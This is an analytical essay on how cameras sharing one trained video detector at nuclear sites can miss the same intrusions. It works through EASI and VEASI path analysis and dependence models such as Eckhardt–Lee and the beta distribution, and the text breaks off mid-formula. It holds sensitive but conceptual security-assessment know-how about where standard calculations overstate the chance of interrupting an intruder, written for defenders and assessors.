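# Correlated missed detections when many security cameras share one detection model

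## Detection, missed detections and what independence means

Nuclear sites use more than one sensor to guard against theft and sabotage, on the reasoning that an intruder missed by one will probably set off another. But if two cameras tend to miss the same intrusions, the second adds little to the first, however well each performs in its own tests. Engineers call such misses correlated. The problem has become more pressing as security engineers adopt software that analyses video, because many cameras can run the same trained detector and so share its weaknesses.

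### From an alarm to a detection

The fences, sensors, procedures and guards that protect a site make up its physical protection system. *Nuclear Power Plant Security Assessment Technical Manual* (Whitehead, Potter and O'Connor, 2007), from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, divides the work of such a system into detection, delay and response. Sensors reveal the intruder, barriers slow the intruder down, and guards arrive to stop the attempt. Delay before the first alarm does not help the defence, because the guards have not yet been alerted. If the system misses an intruder at the outer fence, the delay from that fence therefore does not help. The EASI formula (Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption) combines detection, delay and response times to give the chance that the guards arrive in time.

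An alarm by itself does not count as a detection. In the account that Whitehead and colleagues give, a sensor reacts to something and sends a signal, the alarm station displays it, and a person there decides whether the alarm is valid. If that person dismisses a real intruder as a stray animal, no detection has taken place. Training slides from the US agency that runs the international nuclear security programme, the National Nuclear Security Administration's *PPS Design* (2025), reduce this to a product:

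P_D = P_S × P_A

Here P_S is the probability that the sensor alarms on an intrusion, P_A is the probability that the operator assesses the alarm correctly, and P_D is the detection probability. If a sensor alarms on 95% of intrusions and operators correctly assess 95% of those alarms, the detection probability is about 90%. The remaining 10% is the miss probability, p. P_D and p are averages over the weather, light and kinds of intruder the sensor encounters. Multiplying P_S by P_A is valid if P_A covers only intrusions that raised an alarm. Multiplying the miss probabilities of several cameras to find the probability that they all miss an intrusion assumes that their misses are independent.

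The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors in the United States, uses "detection" to mean only what the Department of Energy calls "sensing", the alarm without its assessment, as Horowitz (2026) points out in *Topical Report for DMA*, a set of Sandia slides on licensing a new detection system. So when NRC guidance recommends a 90% probability of detection with 95% confidence, the figure refers to P_S. A detection probability that includes assessment can be no higher than P_S.

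Horowitz reports that one way to meet that recommendation is to run thirty tests and get thirty alarms. A sensor that alarmed on only 90% of intrusions would pass all thirty tests about 4% of the time (0.9 to the thirtieth power), so thirty alarms are fair evidence that the sensor's true detection rate is at least 90%. But these tests cover only one sensor, and because they produce no misses, they can't show whether its misses would coincide with another sensor's.

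### What a learned video detector does

On a traditional perimeter, operators use cameras mainly for assessment. A microwave beam or a fence sensor raises the alarm, and the operator looks at the video to find out why. Video analytics software can make the camera a sensor too, and the National Nuclear Security Administration lists it among exterior sensors, next to microwave and fence-mounted systems.

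Developers train a learned detector on images they have collected and labelled, for instance as "person" or "background". A training procedure adjusts the program's weights, a very large set of numbers, until its outputs mostly agree with the labels. The weights then stay fixed in ordinary operation. For each new image or short clip, the program uses the weights to compute a confidence score from the pixels, such as a number between 0 and 1 for "person", and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, an intruder who scores 0.62 sets off an alarm and one who scores 0.41 does not. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would also catch the second intruder, but deer and swaying branches would set off more false alarms.

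In an early Sandia experiment, described in *Physical Security Assessment Using Temporal Machine Learning* (2018), Galiardi, Verzi and colleagues took two image-recognition networks that other researchers had already trained on general pictures. They removed the last layer of each and fed the remaining layers' output into smaller networks that follow a scene from frame to frame. Their footage showed a fence line by day and night, in sun and rain, with and without people. The best combination sorted 93.1% of the clips correctly into "person" and "background". This accuracy should not be read as a detection probability, because it combines false positives, which take up some of an operator's attention, with false negatives, which, as Galiardi and colleagues note, are missed intrusions.

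Cameras share a model when the same trained detector, with identical weights, processes their video. Adding a camera then adds another viewpoint, but the detector still turns pixels into a score in the same way.

The same kind of software can also serve as an alarm filter, which receives alarms from several sensors and suppresses those it classifies as harmless. Galiardi and colleagues proposed a filter that analyses the video leading up to a sensor alarm before any operator is notified. If the software assigns high confidence to a harmless cause, it logs the alarm without displaying it. In less certain cases it may show the operator a warning with its best guess, and it passes on a confident "intrusion" immediately. In the product above, the filter's performance becomes part of P_A. If the filter classifies a real intruder as harmless, that counts as a miss even though the sensor worked,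 and because one filter can serve many sensors, its errors can suppress the alarms of all of them.

### Why sites want one

The main attraction is fewer nuisance alarms, which have a real but harmless cause such as an animal or blowing foliage. (Engineers reserve "false alarm" for one with no apparent cause.) The NRC guidance that Horowitz summarises recommends no more than one nuisance alarm and one false alarm per zone per day, with zones of at most 100 metres. Bad weather can push the number far above that. Sandia National Laboratories (2024) reported about 5,000 alarms from radar and video on one rainy day at a traditional perimeter. At ten seconds each, an operator would need almost fourteen hours to review them.

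To reduce nuisance alarms, Sandia developed Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA), a filter that combines the outputs of radar, video and other sensors and uses an intruder's purposeful movement to distinguish real alarms from those caused by rain and foliage. On that rainy day it let through no nuisance alarms. A filter that suppressed every alarm would give the same result, so the detection tests matter more. Russell (2026), in *Security Systems of the Future for SMRs and Microreactors*, reports a trial outside the fence line with four kinds of intruder movement and 35 attempts at each, in which the system missed none. By the same reasoning as with the thirty tests, 35 out of 35 supports a sensing probability of about 92% at 95% confidence. These are good results, but they come from staged trials by the laboratory that developed the system. Horowitz envisages using DMA for both detection and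 assessment at commercial reactors, which would require further performance tests and either exemptions from existing rules or approved alternatives to them.

Cost and staffing matter too. Russell ranks physical security high among the operating costs of nuclear plants, and estimates that a DMA-based perimeter for a small modular reactor would cost 40% less than a traditional design, partly because it needs no cable trenches or perimeter lighting for detection. In Britain, the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA), which cleans up old nuclear sites, is funding a £2 million project on cheaper remote perimeter monitoring, according to the NDA's *I imagined a concrete jungle not a nature reserve*. The specification for a British monitoring trial, *Remote Monitoring of Sensitive Sites Phase 2*, calls for an autonomous system that needs minimal human involvement but that the control room can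 override.

Specialists seem enthusiastic about using AI for physical security, with some reservations. In *Artificial Intelligence for (AI) Nuclear Security*, Baweja, Jain and Evans (2025) gathered the views of 15 experts from US national laboratories. A majority chose physical security monitoring as a priority for AI, with video surveillance, perimeter detection and alarm assessment as the promising uses. The experts suggested fewer staff hours on routine monitoring as one measure of success, and they wanted AI to support human decisions rather than replace them. The group is small, and its answers are more about what would be worth doing than what sites have already installed.

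### Three cameras, two extremes

Suppose three cameras cover the same ground, each detects 90% of intrusions, and an alarm from any one of them is enough to alert the operators. Suppose also that the operators assess every alarm correctly. The probability that an intruder gets through unnoticed is then the probability that all three cameras miss.

The 90% does not settle it. What settles it is how far a miss by one camera changes the odds for the next. Write M1 for the event that camera 1 misses an intrusion, and M2 for the event that camera 2 misses the same one. The two misses are independent if

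P(M2 | M1) = P(M2)

The left side is a conditional probability, the chance that camera 2 misses given that camera 1 has missed. In words: learning that camera 1 missed must leave the chance of a miss by camera 2 exactly where it was. With three cameras, learning that cameras 1 and 2 both missed must also leave the chance for camera 3 unchanged. The joint miss probability, the chance that all three miss the same intrusion, always obeys the chain

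P(all miss) = P(M1) × P(M2 | M1) × P(M3 | M1 and M2)

Independence allows an analyst to replace the two conditional probabilities by the plain miss probabilities and multiply 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1. At the opposite extreme, where the cameras always miss together, both conditional probabilities equal 1, and the product is 0.1 × 1 × 1. Over 1,000 intrusions the average counts look like this:

| Intrusions out of 1,000 | Independent misses | Misses always together |
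|---|---|---|
| Camera 1 misses | 100 | 100 |
| Cameras 1 and 2 both miss | 10 | 100 |
| All three miss | 1 | 100 |

The same three cameras, with the same individual scores, let through either 1 intrusion in 1,000 or 1 in 10. The rate cannot be higher than 1 in 10, because an intrusion gets through only if all three cameras miss it, and camera 1 misses only 1 in 10. At that rate, the site gets no more protection from three cameras than from one.

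Cameras can be physically separate without their misses being independent. They may have separate power supplies, cables and mountings, and a miss by camera 1 does not affect camera 2. But that miss makes it more likely that there was fog that night, or that the intruder's appearance was unlike anything in the training images, and either would make camera 2 more likely to miss as well. The intruder's appearance matters especially when the cameras share a model, because camera 2 applies the same weights to its own view of the same person.

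The cameras' views differ in angle, distance and background, so they probably won't always agree. The truth for a shared model should lie somewhere between complete agreement and independence. (Sensors can do better than independence if each works best where the other is weak. Designers who pair different kinds of sensor hope for this, but there is little reason to expect it from copies of one detector.) Complete agreement and independence give results that differ by a factor of one hundred, which is too wide a range for an analyst who needs a single number.

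Security engineers have long faced the same independence condition with nuisance alarms rather than missed detections. Whitehead and colleagues describe a rule under which the system alarms only if two sensors react within T minutes of each other. If the sensors produce N1 and N2 nuisance alarms an hour, the pair produces about (T/60) × N1 × N2 an hour. With two nuisance alarms an hour from each sensor and a half-minute interval, the pair would produce one every thirty hours. The manual specifies that the nuisance alarms must be uncorrelated, as with a seismic sensor and an electric-field sensor, which respond to different things. Two cameras that share a model and watch the same hedge in wind and rain would not meet this condition, and their missed detections cannot be assumed independent either.

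### Common cause and common mode

Reliability engineers have two terms for failures that come in groups. In a common-cause failure, one cause makes several components fail, though they may fail in different ways. For example, a power cut stops the kitchen clock and thaws the food in the freezer. In a common-mode failure, several components fail in the same way, though the causes may differ. For example, two alarm clocks stay silent in the morning, one because its battery is flat and the other because its owner set it for the evening.

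Standards bodies define common-mode failure differently. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats it in its 2022 glossary as a type of common-cause failure, so the two clocks would not qualify. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) requires only that the components fail in the same mode and allows for different causes. The IEC's definition is more convenient for cameras because an analyst can record two cameras missing the same intrusion as a common-mode failure before anyone knows why they missed it.

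If a spider's web covers the lens of camera 1 while low sun dazzles camera 2, both miss by coincidence, and the 1 in 1,000 figure already allows for coincidences. The excess over that figure comes from causes that the cameras share. The IEC defines common-cause failures as failures of items "which would otherwise be considered independent of one another", and the University of Idaho's *Common cause failures* lists them among the reasons why a classical reliability model can dangerously underestimate risk. Some shared causes are obvious, such as a power cut that blanks every screen in the alarm station. A weakness in a shared model is harder to notice because the pictures stay clear and the equipment keeps working, so the only sign is a missing alarm. The chance that all three cameras miss lies between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, depending on how much of each camera's 10% miss rate comes from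 such weaknesses.

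## How path analysis turns sensor scores into a chance of timely interruption

The value of an alarm depends on how much time it leaves the response force. Security analysts therefore model an intrusion as a path, the ordered steps an intruder would have to take to reach a target. For each path, they calculate the probability of interruption, P(I), which is the chance that the response force learns of the intrusion early enough to arrive in time. As part of this calculation, they multiply the miss probabilities of successive sensors, treating the misses as independent.

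Many versions of the calculation descend from EASI, a method that Bennett (1977) presented in *EASI* as simple enough for a programmable pocket calculator. Bennett cautioned that its usefulness depends on whether the user can identify the important paths and find data that reflect the conditions on them. *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators* (Bennett and Sasser, 1978) gives the mathematics in an appendix.

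### One sensor

In EASI, an alarm means a message that reaches the response force. For a single sensor its probability is

P(A) = P(D) × P(C)

where P(D) is the detection probability and P(C) is the probability that the site succeeds in passing the message to the response force.

The rest is a race. Write t_a for the time the intruder still needs when the sensor reacts, and t_r for the time the response force needs. The guards win if t_a − t_r is greater than zero. Neither time is certain, so Bennett and Sasser treat both as independent random quantities with normal (bell-shaped) distributions. The margin between them is then also normal. Its mean, μ, is the expected value of t_a minus the expected value of t_r, and its variance, σ², is the sum of the two variances. The chance that the guards arrive in time, given an alarm, is the chance that this margin is positive. A pocket calculator of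 the 1970s could not easily compute that from the normal curve, so EASI uses an approximation:

P(R|A) ≈ e^(1.7μ/σ) / (1 + e^(1.7μ/σ))

If the guards and the intruder need the same time on average, μ is zero and the formula gives 0.5. If the guards are ahead by two standard deviations, it gives about 0.97. With one sensor, P(I) is P(R|A) × P(A).

### Several sensors

With more sensors, what counts is the first alarm, because the guards set out when they receive it. The second sensor therefore adds to P(I) only in those intrusions where the first raised no alarm, and the third only where the first two raised none:

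P(I) = P(R|A1) P(A1)
+ P(R|A2) P(A2) × (1 − P(A1))
+ P(R|A3) P(A3) × (1 − P(A1)) (1 − P(A2)) + …

Bennett and Sasser illustrate this with an imaginary saboteur who gets through a fence, crosses open ground, forces a locked outer door, walks down a corridor and forces a second locked door to reach the target. The camera covering the open ground has a detection probability of 0.3, and the sensor on each door has a detection probability of 0.97. P(C) is 0.9, and the response force takes four minutes on average.

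EASI places every sensor at the start of a task. A door sensor that reacts when the door opens therefore counts from the beginning of the next task, after the intruder has already spent three minutes on the door. The camera is harder to place, since it watches the ground for as long as the crossing lasts. Bennett and Sasser put its detection point halfway across and call the choice arbitrary. Working through their figures gives:

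| Sensor | Minutes left after its alarm | P(A) | Chance that guards arrive in time | Chance that the first alarm comes from here | Contribution to P(I) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 7.6 | 0.270 | 1.000 | 0.270 | 0.270 |
| Outer door | 3.6 | 0.873 | 0.128 | 0.637 | 0.082 |
| Inner door | 0.1 | 0.873 | 0.000 | 0.081 | 0.000 |
| Total | | | | 0.988 | 0.352 |

The response force receives an alarm in almost 99% of intrusions but arrives in time in only about 35%. The two excellent door sensors contribute little because their alarms come too late. Even if both were perfect, P(I) would rise only to 0.354. Bennett and Sasser improve the camera's detection probability from 0.3 to 0.8, which raises P(I) to 0.751. Keeping the original camera but cutting the response time from four minutes to two raises P(I) more, to 0.907, because the guards then have enough time to arrive after an alarm at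 the outer door.

### The critical detection point

On this path the camera is the critical detection point, the last point at which an alarm still leaves the guards enough time to respond. An alarm at the outer door leaves them 3.6 minutes when they need four, but EASI still gives the sensor there a partial credit of 0.128 because intruders are sometimes slow and guards sometimes quick.

A later teaching version, VEASI (the V stands for "very simplified"), makes the boundary hard. As the International Training Course's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a Sandia teaching text, explains, VEASI uses fixed delay times and a planned response time that the guards can reliably meet. It also leaves out the communication probability. Every sensor up to and including the critical detection point then counts in full, and every later sensor counts for nothing:

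P(I) = 1 − (product of the miss probabilities up to the critical detection point)

The course's example is an attack on a pump, with guards who need 120 seconds to arrive. The detection probabilities are 0.1 at a fence, 0.6 at an outer door, 0.7 at a wall, 0.9 at an inner door and 1.0 at the pump itself. The intruder has 224 seconds of work left after the outer door but only 104 after the wall, so the outer door is the critical detection point, and P(I) is 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.64. The wall, inner door and pump have the highest detection probabilities, but detection there comes too late to count. If the guards could arrive in 100 seconds, detection at the wall would also count, and P(I) would rise to 0.892.

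Correlated misses among cameras that share a model therefore do harm when the cameras are early enough on the intruder's path for guards to respond in time. If an alarm from either of two sensors near the target would come too late, it hardly matters whether they miss together. The early sensors on a path are usually outdoors, where video analytics also looks most attractive. A site with a slow response may get most of its P(I) from a few perimeter cameras.

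### Where the calculation relies on independence

The independence assumption matters most where the (1 − P(A)) factors are multiplied. Bennett and Sasser state that the times are independent but never state that the misses are, although the multiplication requires it. The International Training Course is more explicit, defining independence and teaching students in its slides to combine "sequential, independent probabilities of detection". But its list of VEASI's limitations, which includes the single path and the reliance on estimates, omits the possibility that sensors miss together.

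This simplification was reasonable for the equipment of the time, because fog that hides an intruder from a camera does not affect a door switch. It fits Bennett and Sasser's second example, an imaginary theft, less well. The thief crosses the same open ground on the way in and out, and the analysts enter the same camera twice, as sensors 1 and 5. The formula treats the second crossing as a fresh 30% chance of detection, although the same camera has already missed the same person. This barely affects the result, because by then the thief is a minute from escape and the guards need four minutes to respond, but it could matter if the way out were longer.

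An analyst can also multiply miss probabilities before starting the path calculation. The course shows students how to save spreadsheet rows by merging several sensors into one entry, so two doors that each have a detection probability of 0.5 become a single portal with 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. An analyst who merged three 90% cameras covering the same ground this way would enter 0.999. Anyone reviewing the path later would see one very good sensor, with no sign that the figure assumes the three cameras miss independently.

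EASI also multiplies by P(C), the chance of successful communication with the guards, separately at each sensor. Suppose two sensors are certain to detect an intruder early enough for the guards to respond, and P(C) is 0.9. EASI gives a P(I) of 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99 because it treats the two alarms as separate attempts to reach the guards. If both alarms depend on one radio link that is either working or broken that night, P(I) is only 0.9. Adding sensors cannot raise P(I) above the reliability of a link they all need. With P(C) at 0.9, EASI gives the theft example a P(I) of 0.910, or 0.981 when the guards need only two minutes, and both figures exceed the 0.9 limit that a shared link would impose.

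Terao and Suzuki at the Japan Atomic Energy Agency drew the calculation as an event tree (summarised in JAEA, 2014). The tree splits at each sensor into "detected" and "undetected", and only the undetected branch continues to the next sensor. The formula therefore carries forward 1 − P(D) instead of 1 − P(A). If a sensor detects the intruder but the message fails, later sensors cannot make up for it, so the result for the two perfect sensors is 0.9. When P(C) is the same at every sensor, the result is exactly the same as for a single link that works or fails for the whole intrusion. The tree would be too pessimistic for a site where each alarm had its own route to the guards. On the 1978 sabotage path the difference is small, 0.348 against 0.352.

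Assessment raises the same problem. Because P(D) includes it, a path with four sensors contains four separate chances of a correct assessment, even if one operator or one alarm filter judges all four alarms. If a filter has classified an intruder as an animal once, it seems quite likely to do so again. (The Japanese version puts the guard's interpretation in P(C), where a mistake about the first detection is final.)

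Assuming that task times are independent has a less predictable effect. Bennett and Sasser add the variances of the remaining tasks, which is valid if an intruder's speed at one task is unrelated to their speed at the next. But a badly equipped intruder would probably be slow at all of them. From the camera onwards, the standard deviation of the intruder's remaining time is 0.48 minutes if the tasks are independent and 0.92 minutes if they all run fast or slow together. In the second case, the chance of arriving in time after an alarm at the outer door rises from 0.128 to about 0.18, because guards who are late on average are more likely to arrive in time when the intruder's time varies more. If the guards were early on average, the same change would lower their chance. Assuming independent task times can therefore make the estimate too high or too low, whereas positively correlated misses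 always make the probability that two sensors both miss higher than the product of their individual miss probabilities.

### A form that allows dependent misses

The formula needs only a small change to drop the assumption that misses are independent. Let S(i) be the chance that an intruder passes sensors 1 to i without any alarm reaching the response force. Before the first sensor, S(0) = 1. The curve of S along the path resembles a survival curve in medicine, which shows the share of patients still alive after each year.

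S can only fall as the intruder goes on. If there has been no alarm through sensor i − 1, then either sensor i raises the first one or there is still no alarm through sensor i. The chance that the first alarm comes from sensor i is therefore S(i − 1) − S(i), and

P(I) = Σ P(R|Ai) × [S(i − 1) − S(i)]

with the sum running over all the sensors on the path. In the sabotage example S falls from 1 to 0.73 at the camera, to 0.093 at the outer door and to 0.012 at the inner door. These drops are the "first alarm" column of the table.

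That argument does not assume the sensors are independent, so the formula holds even when they are not. If they are independent, S(i) is the product of the (1 − P(A)) factors, and the formula reduces to EASI. Otherwise, the analyst has to get S(i) another way, for instance from tests in which all the sensors face the same intrusions.

It also shows which joint probabilities matter. Suppose, as in VEASI, that the guards always arrive in time after an alarm at or before the critical detection point, sensor k, and never after a later one. The drops up to k then add up to

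P(I) = 1 − S(k)

Path analysis reduces each path to one number, S(k), the chance that every sensor up to the critical detection point fails to raise the alarm. If communication is left out, as in VEASI, S(k) is the joint miss probability of those sensors. Correlated misses make it larger than the product of the sensors' individual miss probabilities, sometimes by enough to change which path is weakest.

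In the 1978 example, the guards are in time after a camera alarm and mostly too late after any other, so P(I) depends almost entirely on S(1), which involves one sensor and no multiplication. Even if the camera also missed every intrusion that the outer door sensor missed, P(I) would fall only from 0.352 to 0.347. EASI's best-known assumption, that sensors miss intrusions independently, therefore does little harm in this example.

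EASI also assumes that earlier misses are unrelated to how quickly the intruder and the guards move. P(R|Ai) should be the chance that the guards arrive in time given that sensor i raised the first alarm, which means that all the earlier sensors missed, but EASI calculates it from average task times. If a detector tends to miss people who move slowly, the intruders it misses will be slower than average. If they stay slow, the guards will have more time than the averages suggest, and the formula will understate P(I). Fog could have the opposite effect by hiding the intruder from the first camera and also slowing the guards' vehicles. An analyst could deal with both problems by running the calculation separately for each set of conditions and averaging the results, provided there are enough data on each.

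### Searching for the weakest path

EASI evaluates one path at a time, but a site has many. Sandia National Laboratories' *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model* describes a 1980s version for personal computers that could plot how P(I) changes with the inputs, but it also handled one path at a time. Sandia advised users to examine every path at a simple facility and, at a complex one, to find the weak paths first with a larger program.

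The larger programs use an adversary sequence diagram. The analyst draws the site as nested areas, with the target in the innermost. A protection layer separates each area from the next and consists of elements such as gates, doors and walls, each with a detection probability and a delay. A path picks one element from every layer. The International Training Course's imaginary facility has layers of 2, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1 elements, which makes 72 ways in. A thief also has to get out, which makes 72 × 72, or 5,184, paths. PANL, the program that students on the course used, calculates P(I) for all the paths and ranks them from lowest to highest. Sandia National Laboratories' *Multipath Very-Simplified Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption v. 2.1*, a training tool from 2017, does a similar search.

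The lowest P(I) among the paths then represents the whole site. The IAEA's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities* (2025) calls the results of path analysis "simplified estimates", but it measures a design's ability to interrupt an intruder by the P(I) of its most vulnerable path and advises improvements if that figure is too low. An error in the joint miss probability can therefore make the weakest path look adequate or lead the program to pick the wrong path as the weakest.

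Recent work on these tools has mostly dealt with uncertainty. In *The development of EASI-based multi-path analysis code for nuclear security system*, Andiwijayakusuma, Setiadipura and colleagues (2022) criticize EASI for using a single value for each detection probability. Ozkutuk and Chirayath's program, in *Vulnerability Assessment of a Physical Protection System Design*, simulates 100,000 intrusions at an imaginary institute. It draws a new detection probability for each layer in every simulation and lets the critical detection point change from one simulation to the next. With paths chosen at random, the mean P(I) was 0.86 for each of the three distributions they used.

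This sort of variation does not by itself account for correlated misses. Ozkutuk and Chirayath describe no link between the draws for different layers. If the draws are independent, the results spread out, but the mean probability that every layer misses still equals the product of the layers' average miss probabilities. To represent shared weaknesses, the program would have to draw one set of conditions for each simulated intrusion, such as a foggy night, and lower the detection probability of every affected camera together.

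No public path-analysis tool seems to accept dependent sensors, though a laboratory may well have an unpublished one. VEASI takes each sensor's detection probability, its position and the delay. Ozkutuk and Chirayath's program takes much the same inputs, plus the type of delay. Neither has an input for whether two cameras run the same model. Analysts can also lose this information when they draw the diagrams, because the International Training Course advises them to merge elements of one layer if their detection and delay values are identical. Two cameras with equal scores could be merged even if only one of them shared its model with the cameras in the next layer.

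For a single path, the analyst can correct for this by replacing each later sensor's detection probability with its detection probability given that all the earlier sensors missed. The program then multiplies as before, and by the chain rule the product is correct. If the second of two 90% cameras catches only half of what the first one misses, the analyst enters 0.9 and then 0.5. But the 0.5 applies only to this pair of cameras in this order. On a path where a different sensor comes before the second camera, the right figure might be 0.9 again, and a program that stores one detection value for each element cannot store both.

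## How to calculate the chance that every camera misses when misses are correlated

To account for shared weaknesses in a path calculation, an analyst needs the joint miss probability of the cameras up to the critical detection point. In the earlier example, three cameras cover the same ground and each misses 10% of intrusions. The camera figures that follow are illustrative and were not measured at a site.

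### Limits that always hold

The three scores alone show only that the joint miss probability is between 0 and 0.1. It is 0.1 if the cameras always miss together, as in the earlier case. It can be as low as 0 because each camera misses only a tenth of the intrusions, so each could miss different ones. For any group of sensors, the upper limit is the smallest miss probability in the group, and the lower limit is 0 unless the detection probabilities add up to less than 1.

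The figure for independent cameras, 0.001, is close to the bottom of this range. To narrow the range, the analyst needs either joint tests of the cameras or a model of why they miss together.

### Difficulty that varies from night to night

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, calculate how a shared condition affects two coins. There are two equally likely conditions. Each coin comes up tails with probability 0.4 under one and 0.6 under the other, so it comes up tails half the time overall. The chance that both come up tails is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, compared with 0.25 if the coins were independent. A tail on one coin is slight evidence of the condition that favours tails, so it raises the chance of a tail on the other.

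Fog can have a similar but stronger effect on cameras. Suppose that 90% of intrusions happen on clear nights, when each camera misses 5% of them, and 10% happen on foggy nights, when each camera misses 55%. Suppose also that within each type of night, one camera's misses are independent of the others'.

| | Clear nights | Foggy nights | All nights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of intrusions | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
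| Camera 1 misses | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| Cameras 1 and 2 both miss | 0.0025 | 0.3025 | 0.0325 |
| All three miss | 0.0001 | 0.1664 | 0.0168 |

Each camera still misses 10% of intrusions overall, but all three miss the same intrusion almost 17 times as often as they would if their misses were independent (0.1³ = 0.001). A miss by camera 1 raises the probability that the night is foggy from 10% to 55%, and a second miss, by camera 2, raises it to 93%. The chance of a miss is therefore 0.1 for camera 1, 0.325 for camera 2 if camera 1 has missed, and 0.515 for camera 3 if both others have missed.

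In general, write s for the scenario, meaning the conditions common to all the cameras during one intrusion, and θ(s) for its difficulty, the miss probability of a camera in that scenario. If the cameras are independent within each scenario, the analyst may multiply there and then average over the scenarios:

P(all n miss) = E[θ(s)ⁿ]

E stands for the average, with each scenario weighted by its share of intrusions. Averaging first and multiplying afterwards gives pⁿ, which is never larger. For two cameras the difference is the variance of the difficulty, its mean squared distance from p:

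E[θ(s)²] = p² + Var(θ)

In the fog example, the difficulty is 0.05 below average on 90% of occasions and 0.45 above average on the other 10%, so the variance is 0.0225. Adding 0.01 gives the 0.0325 in the table.

Eckhardt and Lee derived this result for separately written computer programs. Their θ(x) is the proportion of programmers, out of all who might have taken the job, whose program would fail on input x. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, says that R. P. Hughes reached a similar model for hardware at about the same time, apparently without knowing of their work. He explains the model with two pumps in an emergency cooling system. If one fails to start, conditions are probably hard on pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail too.

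The two versions differ in their source of randomness. A program that fails on an input will fail on it every time, so the only uncertainty is which program was written. A pump, however, may fail today and start tomorrow under the same conditions. Cameras that share a model seem to fall between the two, because the model is as fixed as a program but each camera gives it a different view.

Misses are independent only if every scenario that can occur is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee stress that a low miss rate does not imply independence. Cameras that missed 30% of intrusions in every scenario would have independent misses. Very good cameras would have correlated misses if the few they made all came in one kind of weather.

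The miss correlation expresses the same variance on a scale from 0 to 1:

ρ = Var(θ) / (p(1 − p))

In the fog example, ρ is 0.0225 / 0.09 = 0.25. For a given ρ, assuming independence produces a larger relative error when the cameras miss less often. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, measures dependence by dividing the actual rate of joint failure by the product of the individual rates. For two cameras with the same miss probability p, that ratio is 1 + ρ(1 − p)/p. At ρ = 0.2, two cameras that each miss 10% of intrusions miss together 2.8 times as often as they would if their misses were independent. If each misses only 1%, the ratio is 20.8.

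*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) uses an invented example to show how large the error from assuming independence can get. Programs never fail on 99% of inputs. The remaining 1% consists of four kinds of input whose difficulty, the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on them, ranges from 0.1 to 0.7. Overall, a randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If two programs failed independently, both would fail on 0.0034% of inputs (0.58% squared), but in the example both fail on 0.37%, about 110 times as often. The second program succeeds on only about a third of the inputs where the first fails.

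The formula assumes that cameras miss independently of one another within each scenario, which may not hold in practice. Suppose an analyst sorts intrusions by fog alone, although the intruder's appearance also affects detection. On foggy nights, the cameras will still tend to miss the same people, so the calculated chance that every camera misses will be too low. The scenarios have to include every shared condition that affects detection, and nobody can be sure of having listed them all.

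The calculation also assumes a weight for each scenario, which should reflect how often the scenario occurs among intrusions, not in the weather records, because an intruder can choose when to come. If half of all intrusions came on foggy nights instead of a tenth, each of the same three cameras would miss 30% of intruders, and all three would miss the same intruder about 8% of the time. Littlewood points out that the model keeps evidence about how difficult each scenario is separate from evidence about how often it occurs. An analyst who has estimated the difficulty of each scenario can therefore change the weights without testing the equipment again.

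### Sensors of different kinds

So far each scenario has been equally hard for every sensor. In Littlewood and Miller (1989), *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, each method of writing a program has its own difficulty function. For two unlike sensors, A and B, the corresponding result is

P(both miss) = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if scenarios that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. If the two sensors are of the same kind, the covariance becomes the variance, which cannot be negative.

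Suppose half of all intrusions happen by day and half by night. Sensor A misses 2% by day and 18% by night, and sensor B does the reverse, so each misses 10% on average. Two sensors of type A would both miss with probability 0.0164. One of each would both miss with probability 0.02 × 0.18 = 0.0036, whether by day or by night. This is lower than the 0.01 for independent sensors because each covers the hours when the other is weak. The covariance between the misses of A and B is −0.0064.

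If the covariance is negative, an analyst could use the figure for independent misses as a safe upper estimate. But Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify that assumption in a real application, and thought the result might be only a mathematical curiosity. Their doubt concerned software, where an assessor rarely has enough versions to estimate a difficulty function. The assumption is easier to check for sensors, because a site can test the same two types in many conditions. However, a storm that impairs one outdoor sensor often impairs another.

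Pairing two different types of sensor, A and B, can still help when the covariance is positive. If two A sensors have the same joint miss probability as two B sensors, one of each will do at least as well as either pair. This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which states that E[θ_A θ_B] is at most the square root of E[θ_A²] × E[θ_B²]. But if B is much worse than A on average, two A sensors may be better despite their shared weaknesses.

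Littlewood shows how to estimate these probabilities using a small set of made-up records. A system with two components of type A and two of type B faces 20 demands, and failures occur in only four of them. He treats each pattern of failures as its own environment, which he admits is unrealistic, and estimates each type's failure probability there as (r + 1)/(n + 2), where r is the number of failures in n trials. Adding 1 and 2 keeps the estimate from being exactly 0 or 1 when there are few trials. He then multiplies the two components' failure probabilities within each environment and averages the products across environments. An A and a B fail together with probability 0.0656, compared with 0.0906 for two As and 0.0756 for two Bs. The mixed pair has the lowest probability of the three, but it is still more than twice the 0.0288 that independence would give.

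### One correlation, several answers

The fog example has only two levels of difficulty. In practice, difficulty probably varies more smoothly, and the beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, is a convenient way to describe this variation. Nicola and Goyal (1990) proposed it for programs in *Modeling of correlated failures and community error recovery in multiversion software*. If difficulty follows a beta distribution, the number of cameras that miss an intrusion follows a beta-binomial distribution.

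The curve has two parameters, a and b, which the analyst can find from p and ρ:

a + b = 1/ρ − 1, and a = p(a + b)

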